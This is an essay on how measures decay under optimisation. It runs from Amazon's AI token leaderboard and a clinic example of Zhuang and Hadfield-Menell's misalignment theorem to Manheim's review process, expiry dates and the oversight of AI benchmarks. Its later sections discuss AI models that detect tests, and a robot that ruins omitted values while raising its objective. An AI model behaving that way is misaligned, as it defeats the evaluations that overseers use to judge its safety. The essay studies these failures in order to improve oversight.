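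Whether engineers believe Terkowitz will depend on how Amazon uses the numbers. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon discouraged the use of token counts to measure developers' productivity. In October, Terkowitz told engineers that it was appropriate to use these metrics, with judgement, in thinking about their careers. Human Resources Director's *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (2026) points out that his memo doesn't mention whether the metrics affect formal reviews or promotions. Engineers who can't tell may well keep a few agents running to raise their numbers in case they do.

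### When a measure leaves something out

Kirorank counted one thing and ignored most of what Amazon wants from its engineers. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that, under certain conditions, pursuing such an incomplete measure eventually destroys more value than it creates. In the paper's model, a person cares about several attributes of the world but can include only some of them in the objective she gives a robot. The attributes compete for limited resources, and the robot raises its objective as far as it can.

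Suppose a clinic has 80 staff hours a week to divide between promptness, p, and thoroughness, t. Each doubling of the hours spent on either one adds a point of value:

value = log₂ p + log₂ t, where p + t = 80.

The clinic starts with 16 hours on promptness and 64 on thoroughness. It then rewards only promptness, and every month managers move four more hours from thoroughness to promptness.

| Month | Hours on promptness | Hours on thoroughness | Measured score | True value |
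|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 64 | 4.0 | 10.0 |
| 6 | 40 | 40 | 5.3 | 10.6 |
| 12 | 64 | 16 | 6.0 | 10.0 |
| 15 | 76 | 4 | 6.2 | 8.2 |
| 15¾ | 79 | 1 | 6.3 | 6.3 |

The target helps somewhat for six months, but the gain is gone by the end of the year. After that, each halving of the time left for thoroughness subtracts a full point and adds very little to promptness. The loss can grow without limit while the measured score never falls.

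Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result requires two conditions. First, any large enough change to the world, in any direction, must be either impossible or bad overall. Diminishing returns usually ensure this, because a little more promptness eventually isn't worth what the clinic gives up for it. Second, at least one attribute that the measure omits must be able to fall very far. If professional rules guaranteed 16 hours a week for thoroughness, for example, the clinic could lose its gains but could not end up worse off than when it started.

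### How revision prevents the loss

The person in the model can also change the objective at each review, rewarding the attributes that would benefit most from a little more of the shared resource. In the clinic, she first rewards promptness because it gets fewer hours, so an extra hour there is worth more. After six months, an extra hour is worth the same whichever attribute it goes to, so she stops.

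Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, given diminishing returns, each of these steps increases true value if the robot wastes no resources and does not change the world too much between reviews. The first condition means that whatever the robot takes from an omitted attribute must go to the attributes it is rewarded for. If it could ruin an omitted attribute for a negligible gain, no schedule of reviews would be safe, and switching it off immediately would give the best guarantee.

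In the clinic, a yearly review would come just as the last of the gain disappeared. If software moved the hours ten times as fast, the best time to stop would be after 18 days, and the gain would be gone in about five weeks. How often a measure needs review therefore depends on how quickly people or machines can optimise for it.

Revision can also get stuck. Suppose a clinic has 96 hours and spends 16 on promptness, 16 on thoroughness and 64 on teaching junior doctors. Under the same scoring, this split is worth 14 points and an equal split would be worth 15. But if the clinic rewards only promptness, staff may take the extra time from thoroughness instead of teaching, which lowers the score. If it rewards only thoroughness, they may take the time from promptness, with the same result.

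The clinic can solve this by revising its measures while requiring staff to leave everything else unchanged. It can fix thoroughness at 16 hours and have staff find the best balance between promptness and teaching, which gives each 40 hours. It then fixes one of those two, has staff balance the other against thoroughness, and repeats the process. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that repeatedly pairing the most and least valuable uses of resources in this way leads to the best possible outcome.

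All of this assumes that the person can see every attribute and knows how much she values it, even though she can't put them all into the objective. A real clinic that doesn't know how thorough its doctors are won't know when to stop rewarding speed. The theorem is therefore a strong argument for collecting held-back measures, because without them an organisation would be guessing when it revised a target.

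### A procedure for reviewing a measure

*Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) sets out a process for designing measures that also works for reviewing them. The process combines existing research and advice, but Manheim doesn't test it. Each part might have caught a problem with Amazon's leaderboard.

The process begins by establishing what the measure is for, who will use it and whose goals matter. Kirorank's creators wanted to show colleagues how AI could speed up their work. Amazon wants better products at a reasonable cost, so a ranking that serves the creators' aim can still work against the company's.

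The next task is to map how the measured activity is supposed to serve the organisation's purpose. For example, more AI use should produce more working code, which should produce better software for customers. Either link can fail, since an engineer can use AI without producing anything, and more code can make a product worse.

Before launching a measure, its designers should imagine how people will game it, which Manheim calls pre-gaming. One version is a pre-mortem, in which a team imagines that the measure has already failed and works out why. An Amazon engineer doing this exercise would probably have thought of running agents on pointless tasks within a minute. Manheim also warns against closing every loophole with another rule. A school that pays teachers for classroom hours discourages them from planning lessons, but if it also prescribes hours of planning, teachers can no longer decide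 what their own pupils need.

Once the measure is in use, somebody has to watch for the failures the team anticipated. For example, the company can track repeat sales if sales staff might pressure customers, or compare token use with finished work if engineers might waste tokens.

The review ends with a decision to keep, change or abandon the measure. Manheim thinks a mediocre measure is often far worse than none, but an organisation that abandons a target can still collect the data and use it to find people who are doing well and ask them to mentor those who are struggling. Speklé and Verbeeten draw a similar distinction in research described by Nyenrode, a Dutch business university. They say that using measures as incentives in public bodies could lead to goal displacement, and suggest using the information to ask questions and learn instead.

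An organisation that keeps the data may be tempted to attach rewards to it again. Manheim gives the example of England's phonics check for six-year-olds, which was designed to find children at risk of reading problems but soon became a way to judge teachers and schools. An organisation that demotes a target to a diagnostic tool should therefore also write down which uses are prohibited.

### Expiry dates and early reviews

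Manheim recommends deciding in advance when a measure will next be reviewed and what would trigger an earlier review. A stronger version is an expiry date, after which the measure lapses unless someone shows that it still works. This shifts the burden of proof away from critics, who otherwise have to prove that a familiar target does harm, often with data that its defenders control.

Signs that a measure is decaying should trigger a review. Urs Gasser, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Fabienne Marco, writing in Issues in Science and Technology in August 2026, suggest several such signs for AI benchmarks: scores suddenly reach the maximum, the best systems become hard to tell apart, scores rise without any improvement in real use, or there is evidence that test material has got into a model's training data.

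A hospital or a bank can use much the same list of triggers for review. At Wells Fargo the share of accounts that were funded fell for years, but no rule required anyone to reconsider the sales goals. A trigger is most useful if the organisation decides beforehand what will set it off, such as a funding rate below 85 percent, and sends the result to someone who can order a change.

A trigger should start an investigation rather than automatically abolish the target, because each of these signs can have an innocent cause. For example, scores also bunch together when everyone improves, and real outcomes can lag behind a measure by years. Automatic abolition would also give people who dislike the target a reason to set off the trigger.

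### The costs of changing measures

The most obvious drawback of replacing a measure is that results from before and after the change aren't comparable. If a hospital scores 80 on the old measure one year and 68 on the new one the next, nobody can tell whether care got worse. Running both measures for a year solves much of this. If the hospital was also scored on the new measure in the first year and got 65, it has probably improved by three points. The overlap costs money, and it works less well if staff neglect the old measure because they know it is about to be dropped.

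Frequent changes also waste honest effort. A ward that spends a year reorganising around one target may have to undo the work for the next, and staff who expect every target to disappear may ignore them all. But a new measure may be hard to game at first, because people need time to learn how. Organisations can reduce the disruption by announcing changes before the period they apply to and by keeping the purpose stable.

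A manager can also use a revision to hide failure. Suppose a service hasn't changed, and its head can choose between five unrelated replacement measures, each equally likely to have gone up or down by chance. The probability that at least one went up is 31/32, or 97 percent, so she can almost always choose a measure that rose and present the switch as modernisation.

The timing of a revision isn't enough to show bad faith. The NHS considered replacing its four-hour emergency target when hospitals were missing it badly. That is when a ministry would most like to drop a target, but also when people naturally ask whether the target is the right one. To guard against bad-faith revisions, an organisation should publish its reasons for the change and keep publishing the old figures for a few years. Someone who isn't judged on the results should choose the replacement, preferably before seeing how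 the organisation scores on it.

### Changing the purpose itself

A review may find that the measure works but the purpose is out of date. A well-known case is the American charity behind the March of Dimes, which Franklin Roosevelt founded in 1938 to fight polio. It paid for much of the research that led to the Salk vaccine. After the vaccine went into general use in 1955, polio cases fell steeply. The charity still had a national network of volunteers but little left for them to do, so in 1958 it turned to birth defects.

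The sociologist David Sills, who studied the charity's volunteers for his 1957 book *The Volunteers*, treated this kind of change as a succession of goals. It differs from goal displacement because the charity had largely achieved its old purpose and chose a new one openly. The charity could have closed and let its donors choose another cause, and the wish to survive was probably part of its motive for continuing. But donors knew the new purpose and could stop giving, whereas the veterans in Phoenix had no idea that the hospital was protecting its figures at their expense.

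A change of purpose is legitimate only if people with the authority to make it decide openly, and those who relied on the old purpose have a chance to object. It should also be separate from any decision about a missed target. For example, a hospital that fails to shorten its waiting times and then announces that waiting was never important has changed its purpose to suit its results.

Sometimes people have never agreed on an organisation's purpose. Schools are supposed to prepare pupils for jobs, make them curious, produce future researchers and create informed citizens. Manheim points out that these aims often conflict, and that a measure chosen as a compromise may serve none of them. Better test design won't resolve the conflict. He recommends structured discussion first, and thinks a measure based on incompatible goals is often worse than doing nothing.

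*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) makes a similar argument about AI. It distinguishes three sources of misalignment: an AI system's objective may not match what people want, people may lack information about what the system does, and the people it affects may want different things. Fixing one doesn't fix the others, so a system can have a clear objective, work transparently and still serve its developer at the expense of everyone else.

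Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model has a single person decide what counts as valuable, so it leaves out conflicts between people's interests. If a platform's owner revises a recommendation algorithm at every review to increase advertising revenue, the revisions may achieve what the owner wants while making users miserable. LaCroix concludes that institutions have to keep managing such conflicts, including by giving affected communities a way to contest how others set objectives. His framework mainly helps diagnose these conflicts and doesn't specify how much weight a review panel should give users.

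### Overseeing AI through inquiry

Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco propose continually reviewing the whole system of AI oversight. They argue that every benchmark eventually becomes unreliable as developers compete and train on it, so overseers should regularly ask whether they can still trust their instruments. Replacing an unreliable benchmark with a harder one is what the management theorist Chris Argyris called single-loop learning. In double-loop learning, overseers also ask why they thought the old benchmark was adequate.

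Under these proposals, oversight bodies would continually check whether scores still track the abilities and risks they are supposed to measure. Several evaluators with different incentives would review the benchmarks. Each benchmark would become invalid unless someone periodically revalidated it. The evaluators would report separate measures instead of one overall score, since a model can become safer in one respect and worse in another. A platform that judges its algorithm by user engagement would also convene engineers, independent researchers and affected users to ask who is being harmed and what would count as failure.

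Much of this fits the evidence. The theorem on omitted attributes supports frequent revision, and overseers have good reason to doubt the scores of models that can detect tests. Overseers also need data from real use to tell whether a benchmark has stopped working, but a March 2026 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which the three authors cite, found that monitoring after release is much less developed than testing before it.

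They overstate how inevitable the decay is. They write that models adapt directly to AI evaluations because benchmarks feed into what a model learns to maximise. That is true of a benchmark the developer trains on or uses to choose between versions, but much less true of a private test whose results the developer never sees.

Their main analogy is also imperfect. The Hubble telescope's mirror was off by about two microns because the instruments that checked it were faulty. The error was consistent, so engineers could identify and correct it. But a mirror doesn't change in response to being tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars, which they also mention, are a closer parallel, because the company's software detected emissions tests and changed how the engine ran. Regulators need tests that are better calibrated and that such software can't recognise.

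Inquiry without a fixed standard can also let a developer avoid ever failing. Missing a published threshold is a clear failure, but a panel that asks open questions can keep discussing them while the product stays on sale. One of the proposal's examples is closer to a detailed contract than to open-ended inquiry: the US Food and Drug Administration asks makers of AI medical devices to specify in advance how they will modify a device and how they will test each change.

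The speed of review may be the hardest problem. In the theorem, revision works only if the world changes little between reviews. A panel of engineers, researchers and users could easily take six months to report, and models' ability to recognise tests can change a great deal in that time. Gasser and his co-authors accept that existing institutions can't yet work as they describe, and leave it to other researchers to identify which ones could.

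A regulator can keep fixed thresholds for releasing an AI model but make each one expire after a few months, and have evaluators compare test results with incidents in real use before renewing it. If a threshold expires before this review is done, the regulator should require a stricter interim standard, so that developers gain nothing by delaying the review.
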